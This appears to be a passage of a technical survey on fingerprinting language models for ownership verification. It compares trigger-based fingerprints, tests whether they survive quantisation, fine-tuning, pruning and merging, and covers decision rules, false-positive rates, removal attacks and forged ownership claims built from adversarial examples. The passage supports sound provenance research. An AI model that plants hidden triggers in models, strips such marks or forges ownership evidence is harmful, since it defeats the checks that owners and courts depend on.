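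The owner loses the quick test that a single trigger allows, and has to accept slightly distorted text in the chosen domain. The three models tested scored one to three percentage points lower on a French benchmark. The domain also has to allow enough freedom of wording, and a proof or calculation leaves fewer choices between green and red tokens than a conversation does. When *The Shape of Ownership* rebuilt the method with mathematics as the domain, the test failed on a fingerprinted Llama 3.2 3B that always chose the most probable token.

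Secrecy also depends on hiding the domain. A thief who learned that it was French could refuse French queries, but would lose French-speaking customers. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the watermark was detectable only in the chosen domain. However, Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested a closely related method and detected its watermark outside the chosen domain. When they prompted the model with common English words from outside that domain, about 35% of the resulting texts had a $p$-value below 0.01, compared with the 1% expected by chance. That method also tries to suppress the watermark outside its domain, so the finding for French needs an independent check.

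PROSE, the method from *The Shape of Ownership*, puts the signal in the structure of an answer's conclusion. It describes that structure with Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of concepts and their relations. "The total is 12 apples" and "That makes 12 apples in all" can have similar graphs despite their different wording. The owner chooses a private set of graph patterns that suit conclusions in one field, such as ways to connect a calculation with its result. A second language model writes answers whose last sentence follows one of these patterns, and a program discards those that don't match closely enough. The owner then trains their own model on an equal mix of these answers and ordinary instructions.

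The fingerprinted Qwen2.5-3B used one of the patterns in 98 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems. It used none of them in 100 answers on each of five other data sets, including medical and general-knowledge questions. An owner who tests a mathematics service by sending it mathematics problems is hard to tell from a customer, and the replies are normal solutions.

This argument for stealth is plausible, but *The Shape of Ownership* includes no measurement to support it. Someone who reads many of a model's solutions may notice that 98% of them end in a few fixed ways, even if each one looks normal. The team estimated that at most about 3% of answers from models without the fingerprint would match by chance. PROSE also requires more preparation than a trigger, since the owner has to design new patterns for every field and needs a reliable way to recognise them in free text.

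## Testing whether a fingerprint survives changes to the model

Someone who takes a model usually changes it before using it, for example by compressing it to make it cheaper to run or fine-tuning it for a product. Either change can accidentally erase a fingerprint. REEF's scores stayed high on most models changed in these ways, but an injected fingerprint depends on a few learned responses that later changes may disturb. Owners can check this before release by compressing or fine-tuning a copy of the fingerprinted model and sending it the triggers again.

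### What each change does to a learned trigger

A thorough test covers five changes:

1. Quantisation rounds every weight. Four bits allow 16 levels, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the levels are evenly spaced, no weight moves by more than 0.067. A well-trained trigger can tolerate such errors. If the model gives the target token a probability of 99%, that token's score is at least $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ above any other token's.
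2. Small edits to the query leave the weights alone but change the tokens that the model receives.
3. Further fine-tuning moves the weights towards whatever suits the new data.
4. Pruning disables a trigger if it removes weights on which the trigger depends.
5. Merging with another model dilutes the changes that fingerprinting made.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on how much the new data and the trigger rely on the same weights. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the loss on the trigger and $g_D$ the gradient of the loss on the new data. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the trigger's loss by about

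$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta\; g_T \cdot g_D.$$

If the two gradients involve different weights, their product is near zero and the trigger survives. If training on the new data moves the same weights in the opposite direction, the product is negative and the model gradually loses the response.

### Quantisation and edited queries

Quantisation did little damage to fingerprints in most tests. In *CTCC*, 4-bit versions of Llama 2 and Mistral still responded to every CTCC trigger, and 4-bit Llama 3 responded to 99%. Chain & Hash's success rate on 4-bit Llama 3 fell from 100% to 70%, a loss of three of its ten triggers. Russinovich and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation lowered the probability of Chain & Hash's responses by less than 2.5%.

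In a comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, UTF worked 100% of the time at both 8 and 4 bits, but only 89.5% of the time on average before quantisation. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have made the fingerprint more reliable, so the tests may have used different decoding settings.

Editing the query lowered success rates more. The CTCC team randomly deleted 5% or 10% of the characters in each trigger and repeated the test ten times. With 10% deleted, the success rate across the three models was 77% to 81% for CTCC, 75% to 93% for Instructional Fingerprinting, and 28% to 68% for Chain & Hash.

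On Llama 3, Instructional Fingerprinting worked more often with 10% of the trigger's characters missing (92.5%) than with 5% missing (87.5%). This again suggests that the model responds mainly to the dialogue template. A trigger that still works when damaged may also be easier to set off by accident, so Wang, Liu and colleagues require exact triggers and treat a response to a paraphrase as a collision risk.

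UTF has no published deletion test, but it would probably do badly on one. If a trigger has 13 tokens of ten characters each, deleting 5% of its 130 characters removes six or seven. Each deletion changes how the tokenizer splits the string, so the damaged trigger may contain few of the original tokens.

The suspect model's operator can also add instructions to every query. Russinovich and colleagues found that an instruction to answer courteously lowered the probability of Instructional Fingerprinting's response to below 4% on Llama 3 8B Instruct. To prevent this, Chain & Hash trains the model with many different instructions. The responses to its random-token questions then kept a probability above 99% under all seven test instructions, while the responses to its natural questions averaged 83%.

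### UTF after further fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues separately fine-tuned their fingerprinted Llama-2-7B-chat on four data sets: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), Dolly (15,000 instructions), ShareGPT (100,000 conversations) and Aya (200,000 multilingual examples). They used three passes for the two smaller sets and one for the others. The single trigger worked after each fine-tuning, which counts as a 100% success rate. They also say that the fingerprint survived on Vicuna and AmberChat, without giving figures, and do not mention Gemma.

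Cai and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning data rarely contain under-trained tokens, so further training hardly changes those tokens' input and output rows. Aya is the hardest test of the four datasets because multilingual text is more likely to contain tokens such as the Dutch word "Mediabestanden". They did not report how often the trigger's tokens occurred in any of the datasets.

This argument applies to the two embedding tables but not to the layers between them, which process every text. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested UTF on more models, training them for three passes over Alpaca-GPT4, ShareGPT or Dolly. The table gives the range of success rates across the three data sets.

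| Model | UTF, all weights tuned | UTF, LoRA | Instructional Fingerprinting, all weights tuned | Instructional Fingerprinting, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 53–86% | 33–65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 3–74% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 66–91% | 85–100% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0% | 0% | 95–99% | 74–90% |

UTF's perfect result on Llama 2 therefore holds up, but it did not carry over to the other models. Before tuning, UTF averaged 89.5% across four models, which means it worked at least 58% of the time in each, so the failures were not due to poor injection.

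LoRA usually leaves the embedding tables frozen. If it did so here, UTF's failures on Mistral and GPT-J under LoRA must come from changes to the layers between those tables, where rare tokens offer little protection. The contrast between Llama 2 and Llama 3 also counts against Cai and colleagues' explanation. The fingerprint survived on Llama 2, even though Land and Bartolo confirmed a much smaller share of Llama 2's candidate tokens as under-trained than of Llama 3's.

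Wang, Liu and colleagues also report that UTF substantially reduced general performance across 20 benchmarks, a loss that Cai and colleagues' two short-answer tests had not shown. UTF's triggers were conspicuous, as their construction implies. Their mean perplexity under the chat version of Llama 2 7B was 6,792, compared with 60 for ordinary instructions from Alpaca-GPT4.

### CTCC, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash after fine-tuning

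The CTCC paper compared its method with others, but not with UTF. It used LoRA both to inject every trained fingerprint, under the same settings, and to tune the models further afterward. The later tuning was one pass over Alpaca (52,000 examples), or two passes over either Dolly (15,000) or a small version of ShareGPT (6,000).

| Later tuning | Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
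| Alpaca | CTCC | 41.1% | 100% | 100% |
| | Instructional Fingerprinting | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | Chain & Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | CTCC | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| | Instructional Fingerprinting | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | Chain & Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT | CTCC | 90.5% | 77.9% | 93.7% |
| | Instructional Fingerprinting | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| | Chain & Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CTCC did best of the trained fingerprints, although ProFLingo, which leaves the weights unchanged, scored 100% on Llama 2 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. CTCC's worst result, 41.1%, is still useful to an owner with many triggers. If each trigger independently has a 41.1% chance of working, an owner who sends ten has a 96% chance that at least two will work.

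Training on ShareGPT weakened CTCC the most on Mistral and Llama 3, even though ShareGPT was the smallest data set. Its conversations resemble CTCC's triggers more than the single instructions in Alpaca and Dolly do. This fits the gradient argument, since similar inputs depend on many of the same weights. Similarity doesn't explain the drop on Llama 2 after training on Alpaca. That model still responded to 20 of the 48 triggers used in fingerprint training and 19 of the 47 new ones, so having seen a trigger before made almost no difference.

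The version of CTCC with three user messages was less durable. On Llama 2, it kept 35% after Alpaca, 70% after Dolly and 75% after ShareGPT. The two-message version kept 100% on Qwen2.5-14B in all three cases.

### Pruning

Pruning changed how the methods ranked. The CTCC team removed 20% of Llama 2 with Taylor pruning, a structured method that estimates how much each part matters to the model's predictions. CTCC then kept 65% of its triggers, Chain & Hash 70% and Instructional Fingerprinting none. With random pruning of the same amount, the figures were 91%, 30% and 0%. Pruning also made the models worse at predicting text, raising their perplexity on a standard set of English sentences from 48 to 66 with Taylor pruning and to 73 with random pruning.

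Other researchers found Instructional Fingerprinting much more durable under pruning. In a test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, who chose what to remove by the size of the weights, it averaged 91% at the same 20% level. *The Shape of Ownership* tested two methods that remove individual weights, Wanda and SparseGPT, on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.2 3B. Instructional Fingerprinting passed every ownership test at 20% and failed every one at 50%. CTCC failed at 50% on the two models with 3 billion parameters but passed on Qwen2.5-7B, while Chain & Hash passed throughout. A pruning percentage therefore means little without the pruning method and some measure of the damage to the model.

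### Merging

The CTCC team merged its fingerprinted Llama 2 with WizardMath-7B, which is also built on Llama 2. The simplest of its merging methods, task arithmetic, adds up each model's changes to the common base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta_F + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_W.$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of Llama 2, $\Delta_F$ for the changes from fingerprinting, $\Delta_W$ for the changes in WizardMath, and $\alpha$ for the fingerprinted model's share. Ties-merging keeps only the largest changes in each model, uses a weighted vote to decide whether each weight should rise or fall, and averages the changes in that direction.

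| Share of fingerprinted model | Task arithmetic: CTCC | Chain & Hash | Instructional Fingerprinting | Ties: CTCC | Chain & Hash | Instructional Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 100% | 90% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 98% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

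*CTCC* calls Chain & Hash the most fragile method and says it fails even when the fingerprinted model makes up 80% of the merged model. The paper's table supports this only for Ties-merging. With task arithmetic, Chain & Hash lasted longer than Instructional Fingerprinting.

The averaging step in Ties-merging may explain why CTCC succeeded even at a 10% share. Suppose that fingerprinting raised a weight by 0.02 and the merger discarded WizardMath's change to that weight as too small. The average then includes only the fingerprinted model's change, so the weight still rises by 0.02 whatever that model's share. ProFLingo's results support this explanation, because it scored 64% under Ties-merging at every share from 10% to 90%. The merger may have discarded too many of the small changes that Chain & Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting depended on.

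UTF did well in the only merging test that includes it. Wang, Liu and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 7B with the ordinary chat version. When the chat version made up 30% of the result, UTF still worked 100% of the time, while Instructional Fingerprinting fell to 25%. They suggest that UTF survived because the clean model hardly uses the parameters of under-trained tokens, so its changes do not interfere with the fingerprint. They ran this test only on Llama 2, where UTF also survived fine-tuning.

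### Why survival results conflict

Instructional Fingerprinting kept all of its triggers on Llama 3 in one comparison and none in another. In *CTCC*, every fine-tuning run erased the Chain & Hash fingerprint, but Russinovich and colleagues report that it survives three passes of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset.

Several of the negative results come from overlapping teams, so they are not independent evidence. *CTCC*, *EverTracer*, *PREE* (2025) and *KinGuard* share two authors, Zhenhua Xu and Meng Han. Xu, Han and Xing report nearly the same failures as *CTCC*. *KinGuard* gives the same figures as *CTCC* for the rival methods on Llama 2, even though it describes two passes over Alpaca and *CTCC* describes one. *PREE* reports both methods close to zero after tuning until the loss stopped falling. It also reports that Chain & Hash never worked on Qwen2.5, whereas *KinGuard* reports 100% on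 that model before any change, so the way a team sets up a rival method can determine the result.

*The Shape of Ownership* provides a more independent check, testing Qwen2.5-3B after four kinds of fine-tuning. CTCC passed the ownership test after all four. Chain & Hash failed after Alpaca and Dolly but passed after mathematics and French conversations, and Instructional Fingerprinting failed only after Alpaca. *KinGuard* found a similar pattern on Qwen2.5-7B, with Chain & Hash at 0% after both Alpaca and Dolly, and Instructional Fingerprinting at 12.5% and 37.5% respectively. The choice of fine-tuning data clearly affects whether these two fingerprints survive, and Alpaca is a hard test for both.

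#### The method of injection

The clearest evidence that the injection method affects survival comes from a comparison in *CTCC*. On Llama 2, fingerprints injected with LoRA kept 41.1%, 90.5% and 96.8% of their triggers after the three fine-tunings, while fingerprints injected by training all the weights kept 100% each time. *CTCC* acknowledges that LoRA may explain part of Instructional Fingerprinting's failure. It also notes that the near-perfect survival in the original paper was for the adapter version, which needs white-box access, and that the black-box version survived only about 40% of the time.

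LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because Instructional Fingerprinting survived on Mistral in the same experiment. The training examples matter too. Russinovich and colleagues train Chain & Hash on all the weights and put two to five random tokens on either side of each question, so that the model learns to ignore them. They say this padding makes the fingerprint significantly more durable. *CTCC* describes its version of Chain & Hash as only ten question-answer pairs.

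#### The number of triggers and the scoring rule

For Chain & Hash, Russinovich and colleagues report the number of trials needed for a 99% chance of at least two correct answers from ten questions, not the share of triggers that survive. Many models need only one trial, so a trial is presumably a pass through all ten questions.

This scoring can make a weak fingerprint look durable. After Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for three passes on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, the random-token questions needed 25 trials without added instructions. If all ten questions are equally likely to work, that is a success rate of about 3%, which *CTCC* would have reported as nearly zero. The natural questions needed only one trial in the same setting, although the paper describes random questions as more robust.

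Most of the other results were much better. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 3 8B needed one trial with random-token questions and two with natural ones. A single trial is enough only if at least 20% of the triggers work on average, so the scoring rule cannot explain the 0% in *CTCC*. The worst result was 270 trials, for natural questions combined with an instruction to begin every answer with "ANSWER:". Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model matches a response by chance once in 1,000 queries. At that rate, an unrelated model would also produce two matches within 270 trials about 72% of the time, so this fingerprint had not usefully survived.

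KinGuard's "success rate" is an AUC, not a share of triggers. The owner gives the model the first half of each private story and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real second half. The AUC is the probability that a private story scores higher than an unrelated text. A Llama 2 without the fingerprint scored 55%, so KinGuard's 69% after Alpaca and 62% after Dolly are weak results, despite looking far better than the 0% for Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash. ProFLingo, the third rival, succeeded with 100% of its triggers after Alpaca and 74% after Dolly. It did better on Qwen2.5, with 92% to 100% after the three fine-tunings, and on Llama 3 it scored 73% to 81%.

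In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to turn a written description of a trigger and its response into LoRA matrices, which the owner adds to the model. Training this network takes 25 to 120 hours on one processor, but each new fingerprint needs no further training. This suits an owner who wants to give every customer a differently marked copy.

Chen and colleagues selected ten fingerprinted copies of each of 15 models and tuned them for three passes on Alpaca or ChatDoctor. At least nine of the ten fingerprints survived in every model. However, for a fingerprint to count as surviving, the answers to its trigger only need to be significantly more similar to the target than the answers to another prompt, with 100 answers to each. A fingerprint would pass if four of the 100 triggered answers matched the target and all the other answers had no similarity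 to it, but its success rate would be 4% by the exact-match rule in *CTCC*. Chen and colleagues do not compare their method with others or report how often a model without the fingerprint passes.

Differences in training method, data and scoring explain much of the disagreement, but the differences between models remain puzzling. In the CTCC experiment, Instructional Fingerprinting survived on Mistral and vanished from Llama 2, while UTF did the opposite in the test by Wang, Liu and colleagues. *CTCC*, *KinGuard*, *The Shape of Ownership* and Russinovich and colleagues' paper don't include UTF in their comparisons. An owner should therefore test the exact model they plan to release, with many triggers and more than one kind of later training.

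### Survival against someone who wants to remove the fingerprint

Nasery, Contente and colleagues defeated verification for most of the ten schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. Ordinary fine-tuning is a much weaker test, even though several papers call it an attack, because nobody chose datasets such as Alpaca or Dolly to damage a fingerprint. A 100% survival rate after such training is evidence that the fingerprint withstands accidental damage. It supports the claim that the fingerprint would survive if a company adapted and renamed the model without looking for one, but it does not justify calling the method robust against theft.

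This limit affects negative results more than positive ones. If a suspect model still gives the target responses, that is as good evidence of descent as it would be for an unmodified copy. If it does not, the model may be unrelated, or its fingerprint may have been erased by ordinary training or removed on purpose.

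## Setting a decision rule and its false-positive rate

Suppose a suspect model gives the target response to three of an owner's ten triggers. This supports a claim of descent only if unrelated models rarely match on three or more. The owner can estimate how often they do, but the estimate is valid only if the owner decided what counts as a match before sending the first query.

### What to decide before the first query

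An owner with 100 triggers, each with a 1% chance of an accidental hit, can expect about one hit from an unrelated model. Shown alone, that hit looks like strong evidence, but next to 99 failures it looks like chance. A rule written down in advance prevents this kind of selection. It should specify:

- which triggers the owner will send, and how many times each
- what counts as a hit
- how many hits make a match
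- which unrelated models will receive the same triggers as controls

The number of attempts affects the false-positive rate because many services draw their answers at random, so each repetition is another chance of an accidental hit. If an owner keeps asking until two hits appear, almost any service will eventually produce them, even one that doesn't use the owner's model.

UTF counts only an exact match as a hit. Chain & Hash also accepts a reply that begins with the target response and then continues. A looser definition tolerates more tampering but also accepts more coincidental matches. Russinovich and colleagues tested tampering by having GPT-4o paraphrase a model's inputs or outputs. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the average probability of the target responses from 99% to 79%. Paraphrasing the answers left only two hits out of ten, which just met the threshold of two.

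The triggers also need answers that other models would not give. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models share public knowledge and may answer a natural question identically. Its method records the protected model's normal answer to a question, then searches for added text that makes the model switch to an unlikely answer chosen beforehand. Owners who inject fingerprints can more simply discard any trigger that produces the target response in a control model. They should then measure the false-match rate on different control models, because the filtering has removed every trigger that the first ones matched.

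### How many hits to require

If each of $n$ triggers independently has a probability $p$ of a hit, the probability of at least $k$ hits is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Suppose each of ten triggers has a 10% chance of working by accident on an unrelated model and a 50% chance of still working on a derived model after later fine-tuning.

| Hits required | Unrelated models wrongly matched | Derived models detected |
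|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.4% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 62.3% |

Raising the requirement from three hits to five makes false matches about 43 times rarer, but the test misses more than a third of the derived models. Using more triggers works better. With 20 triggers and seven required hits, the false-match rate is 0.24% and the detection rate is 94.2%.

A 10% chance of an accidental hit is pessimistic for a well-designed trigger. Russinovich and colleagues assume 0.1% and require two hits out of ten triggers, which gives a false-match rate of 0.0045%. Because a false match takes two accidental hits, this rate rises steeply with the chance per trigger. If that chance were 1%, the false-match rate would be 0.43%, about 95 times higher. They support the 0.1% assumption with measurements from their four models, which gave the target responses an average probability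 of at most 0.048% before fingerprinting. This is reasonable evidence, but four models are a small sample of those an owner might test.

The independence assumption can fail for both unrelated and derived models. If one unrelated model in ten hits every trigger and the other nine hit none, the average chance per trigger is still 10%, but the false-match rate is 10% whether the rule requires two hits or ten. Fine-tuning can likewise erase all of a model's triggers or none, as it often did in the survival tests, and then lowering the threshold identifies very few additional derived models.

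Accidental hits are most likely to occur together when all triggers share one target response, as in Instructional Fingerprinting and CTCC, because a model that happened to favour that response would hit many triggers at once. Chain & Hash has less of this problem because its triggers usually have different responses, so a model that begins every answer with "Sure" would rarely hit more than one. An owner can avoid assuming that hits are independent by running the complete test on each control model and counting how many pass.

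The same arithmetic applies to fingerprints spread over many answers. *The Shape of Ownership* reports accidental patterns in single answers separately from false matches of whole models, which is good practice. Suppose that each answer from a model without the fingerprint has a 3% chance of matching by accident. If an owner asked 100 questions and required ten matches, 0.09% of unrelated models would pass. A derived model that showed the pattern in only 20% of its answers would still pass 99.8% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation again assumes independent answers.)

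### One hit from UTF, and the false-activation rates in *CTCC*

UTF has a single trigger, so its rule can only be one hit out of one. For Llama 2 7B, the response consists of five tokens from 639 candidates. An unrelated model that answered with five random candidates would match it exactly about once in $10^{14}$ attempts, and most models would never answer with such tokens at all. A single exact match is therefore very strong evidence, as long as the owner recorded the trigger and response in advance and kept them secret. If they leaked, they could end up in another developer's training data, or someone could train them into an unrelated model to discredit the test.

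UTF's more practical weakness is false activation. Random strings sometimes trigger the fingerprint response, which shows a thief what to filter. *CTCC* reports false-activation rates of 2.4% for Instructional Fingerprinting, up to 10% for Chain & Hash, and 0% for its own method.

These rates come from fingerprinted models, while a false match involves an unrelated one, so the rates should not be used as the chance of an accidental hit in the table above. *CTCC* reports that three models without the fingerprint never gave the target response to any trigger. This rules out an obviously bad choice of response, but three models are too few to establish a low false-match rate. Even if 63% of unrelated models passed the test, three in a row would all fail it about one time in 20.

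The 10% may also overstate the problem for Chain & Hash as its developers designed it. Russinovich and colleagues also train the model on rephrased fingerprint questions and unrelated questions, each paired with the original model's answer, so that it learns to give the target responses only to the exact triggers. *CTCC* trained its version on only the ten question-answer pairs. Russinovich and colleagues found leaks in fewer than 1% of cases when they combined other questions with added instructions.

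### Using unrelated models as controls

A control is a model known not to descend from the owner's. Good controls resemble the suspect model in size, tokenizer, training data and date, because these similarities can make unrelated models behave alike. Even if the test flags no control as a match, the owner needs about 300 controls to conclude with 95% confidence that the false-match rate is below 1%.

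*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) includes controls in its decision rule. The tester measures how similar the suspect is to each candidate parent and each control on the same prompts. If a control is the most similar, the test ends without a claim. Otherwise, the tester checks whether the closest candidate is significantly more similar to the suspect than every other model in the comparison.

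That last step needs a correction for the number of comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 64%. The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at 5% by setting stricter p-value limits. For the strongest of 20 results, the limit is 5%/20, or 0.25%.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) obtains its error rate by testing the hypothesis that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. For each prompt, it randomly shuffles the scores among the candidates, and it repeats this many times. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the real one. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the $p$-value is below a level fixed in advance. A low $p$-value means that some candidate is unusually close to the suspect. That candidate could be the suspect's parent or a separately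 trained model that learned from the same data.

Two other methods try to calculate the false-match rate without a large set of controls. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the random order in which the owner's model saw its training examples. Models tend to remember late examples better than early ones, and a derived model inherits this bias. Some examples may be easier than others for an unrelated model, but their difficulty has no systematic relation to the owner's random order. The owner compares the real order with many random reorderings to get an exact $p$-value. This is a much firmer basis than a threshold chosen from a few dozen models, but the owner must have kept a trustworthy record of the order. One version of the test needs only text that the suspect model produced.

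*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates $p$-values from the models' weights. One of its tests has a guaranteed false-positive rate but requires two models with the same architecture. A more general test also handles different architectures and attempts to disguise a model's origin, but it has no such guarantee, so the paper checked it on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For independent pairs, the $p$-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid $p$-values should be, so a cutoff of 1% would flag about 1% of such pairs. For related pairs, the $p$-values were practically zero.

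### Screening thousands of models

A false-positive rate that is acceptable for testing one suspect model can be far too high for searching a model-sharing site. On LeaFBench, REEF had a true-positive rate of 62.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. If an owner ran a test with those rates on 10,000 unrelated models and 10 derived ones, it would flag about 100 unrelated models and 6 derived ones, so about 94% of the flagged models would be unrelated.

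The same test is much more convincing when there is already reason to suspect a model. If other evidence puts the probability of descent at 50%, a positive result raises it to $0.627/(0.627+0.01)$, or 98%. In the Llama3-V case, for example, the matching code and configuration files had singled out one suspect before the developers compared the readings of the bamboo strips.

A search through many models should therefore be used only to choose models for closer inspection. A second test with a false-positive rate of 1% would leave about one of the 100 innocent models under suspicion, if the two tests' errors were independent. Two methods that both compare hidden states would probably flag many of the same innocent models, so the second test should use different evidence, such as the weights. Zhang, Xu and Zheng similarly propose using black-box methods to raise the initial suspicion, then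 giving a trusted examiner temporary access to both models' weights for a forensic comparison.

### Forged claims

So far, we have assumed that the accuser is honest and that false matches arise only by chance. A dishonest accuser can also create one deliberately. The simplest way is to send a suspect model many odd questions, pick a strange answer, and claim that this question and answer were chosen in advance as the secret fingerprint.

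Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a more sophisticated way to make a false claim of theft. The accuser searches for adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model gives a chosen wrong output, and presents them as evidence against a model that nobody stole. Such inputs often transfer, so one optimised on one model also works on others. Liu and Zhang conclude that preventing these false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples in general, which remains unsolved after years of research. They also criticise most ownership schemes for guarding only against dishonest suspects.

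A dated record of the fingerprint stops an accuser who invents it after seeing the suspect's answers, but not one who plans ahead. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an accuser who registers a transferable fingerprint first, then claims ownership of models that other developers register later. In the paper's experiments, a simple method of generating adversarial examples made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer, under three existing tests. Control models offer some protection, because a registered fingerprint that also works on several models certainly unrelated to the accuser's is not evidence against the suspect.

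FIT-Print's remedy is to require specific target outputs, which makes transfer harder. Zhang, Xu and Zheng argue that this reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### How Chain & Hash fixes the responses

Chain & Hash limits an accuser's freedom with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, even a tiny edit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a number chosen in advance.

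1. The owner writes a set $Q$ of questions, ten in the standard version. Each is either a string of ten random tokens or a natural question that users are unlikely to ask.
2. The owner fixes a numbered list $R$ of 256 possible responses, such as "Absolutely" and "That's correct".
3. For each question $q_i$, the owner computes $H_i = \mathrm{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R)$, where $\|$ means joining the texts together. The last byte of $H_i$ is a number from 0 to 255, and it selects the response.
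4. The owner fine-tunes the model to give these responses and keeps the questions secret.
5. In a dispute, the owner reveals $Q$, $R$ and the hash function. Anyone can then recompute the responses and send the questions to the suspect model.

The hash covers all the questions, so editing one changes the required response to every question in the set. This is a good defence against adversarial examples, because each time an accuser edits a question to optimise it for the required response from the suspect model, the required response changes.

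The decision rule that Russinovich and colleagues use requires only two of ten responses to match, but their $(1/256)^{10}$ figure is an upper bound on an accuser's chance of guessing all ten. Suppose an accuser finds 20 questions that the suspect model already answers with something on the list of possible responses, such as "Absolutely". These questions can form 184,756 different sets of ten, and the hash assigns new responses for each set. Each assigned response has a 1/256 chance of matching the model's existing answer, so a set has a 0.067% chance of at least two matches, and about 124 of the sets would pass the test. The accuser could find them on a laptop in seconds without querying the model again, so the claim that forgery is infeasible without fine-tuning does not hold for the two-hit rule alone.

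An owner can prevent such a search by committing to the questions before the suspect model exists. The owner publishes a hash of $Q$, $R$ and a long random number when releasing the model. The hash hides the questions but later lets the owner prove that they have not changed. Russinovich and colleagues' protocol does not include a separately published commitment, and adding one would take almost no effort. The registry also has to limit how many sets each owner may register, or an accuser could register thousands and reveal only the one that happens to work. Testing control models provides another check, since they may also answer "Absolutely" to the same easy questions.

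#### What a valid chain proves

With a commitment in place, a successful test is strong evidence that someone trained the claimant's fingerprint into the suspect model or one of its ancestors. It does not prove that the claimant made the model, because anyone can download an open model, fine-tune their own fingerprint into it and pass the test on that copy and everything built from it.

Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by publication date. Suppose P publishes a fingerprinted model, A fine-tunes it and publishes the result with a new fingerprint, and a third developer builds on A's version. Both P and A can then show valid fingerprints in the third model. P wins by showing that A's version also contains P's fingerprint, since A cannot show that P's original contains A's.

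This works less well for a model that leaks before release, because the thief may publish it first. The earliest public version could then contain both fingerprints. Only the real owner would have a private copy without the other party's fingerprint, but someone would have to examine the private copies and trust their dates. Similarity measures such as REEF also cannot show which model came first, because the score between two models is the same in both directions.

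#### Different copies for different customers

An owner who also wants to know which customer leaked a model can give each customer a copy with its own set of fingerprint questions. Two customers could then compare their copies' answers and suppress any that differ. To counter this, Russinovich and colleagues make every pair of copies share at least two fingerprints. They calculate that this takes at least $N(N-1)$ fingerprints for $N$ copies, or 90 for ten customers.

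### When the suspect controls the service

A commitment restrains the accuser but not the suspect, who can read the test queries sent to a stolen model and alter its answers. Questions revealed in one lawsuit can also become useless in the next, because the suspect can pass them to others, who train their copies of the model to forget them. In *iSeal* (2026), Xiong, Wu and colleagues designed a fingerprint for this situation.

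In iSeal, a trusted registration authority draws a secret key and uses it to generate an encoder, a small program that turns ordinary sentences into unreadable strings. The owner trains the model to turn these strings back into the original sentences. A judge later encodes a sentence, sends the string to the suspect's service and checks whether the answer resembles the original. The design protects three things:

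- The secret. The encoder is not part of the model, so a thief who has all the weights still cannot generate test queries. When the team tried random strings and encoders with wrong keys, none activated the fingerprint.
- Later lawsuits. The judge uses a new sentence each time, and training a model to forget one disclosed pair did not disable the others.
- The reading of the answer. The judge accepts an answer that is similar enough to the sentence, and an error-correcting code helps to recover text that the suspect has partly changed.

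Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models under more than ten attacks, including deleting words, substituting synonyms and paraphrasing. But a suspect who controls the service can refuse to answer, and because the encoded queries look nothing like normal requests, a filter for unreadable input could block the whole test. The judge might treat systematic refusal as suspicious, although many honest services could have reasons to reject gibberish.

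The scheme also depends on an honest authority and judge, and its similarity threshold must be set as carefully as a hit-count threshold. Xiong and colleagues evaluated thresholds by comparing fingerprinted models with their unmodified base models. False matches are probably rare, because an unrelated model is unlikely to reconstruct an encrypted news sentence, but a court would have more reason to rely on a false-positive rate measured on independent models. The fingerprint also lowered scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 60% to 59% for Llama 2 13B and from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B.

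### Fingerprints as legal evidence

A Chinese case about an image model suggests how a court may weigh technical evidence that one model came from another. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, introduced an effect that turned users' photos and videos into cartoon characters. Seven weeks later, Yiruike's app B612 launched a similar one. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court upheld a judgment against Yiruike on 31 March 2025. The ruling protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair competition law, not copyright law.

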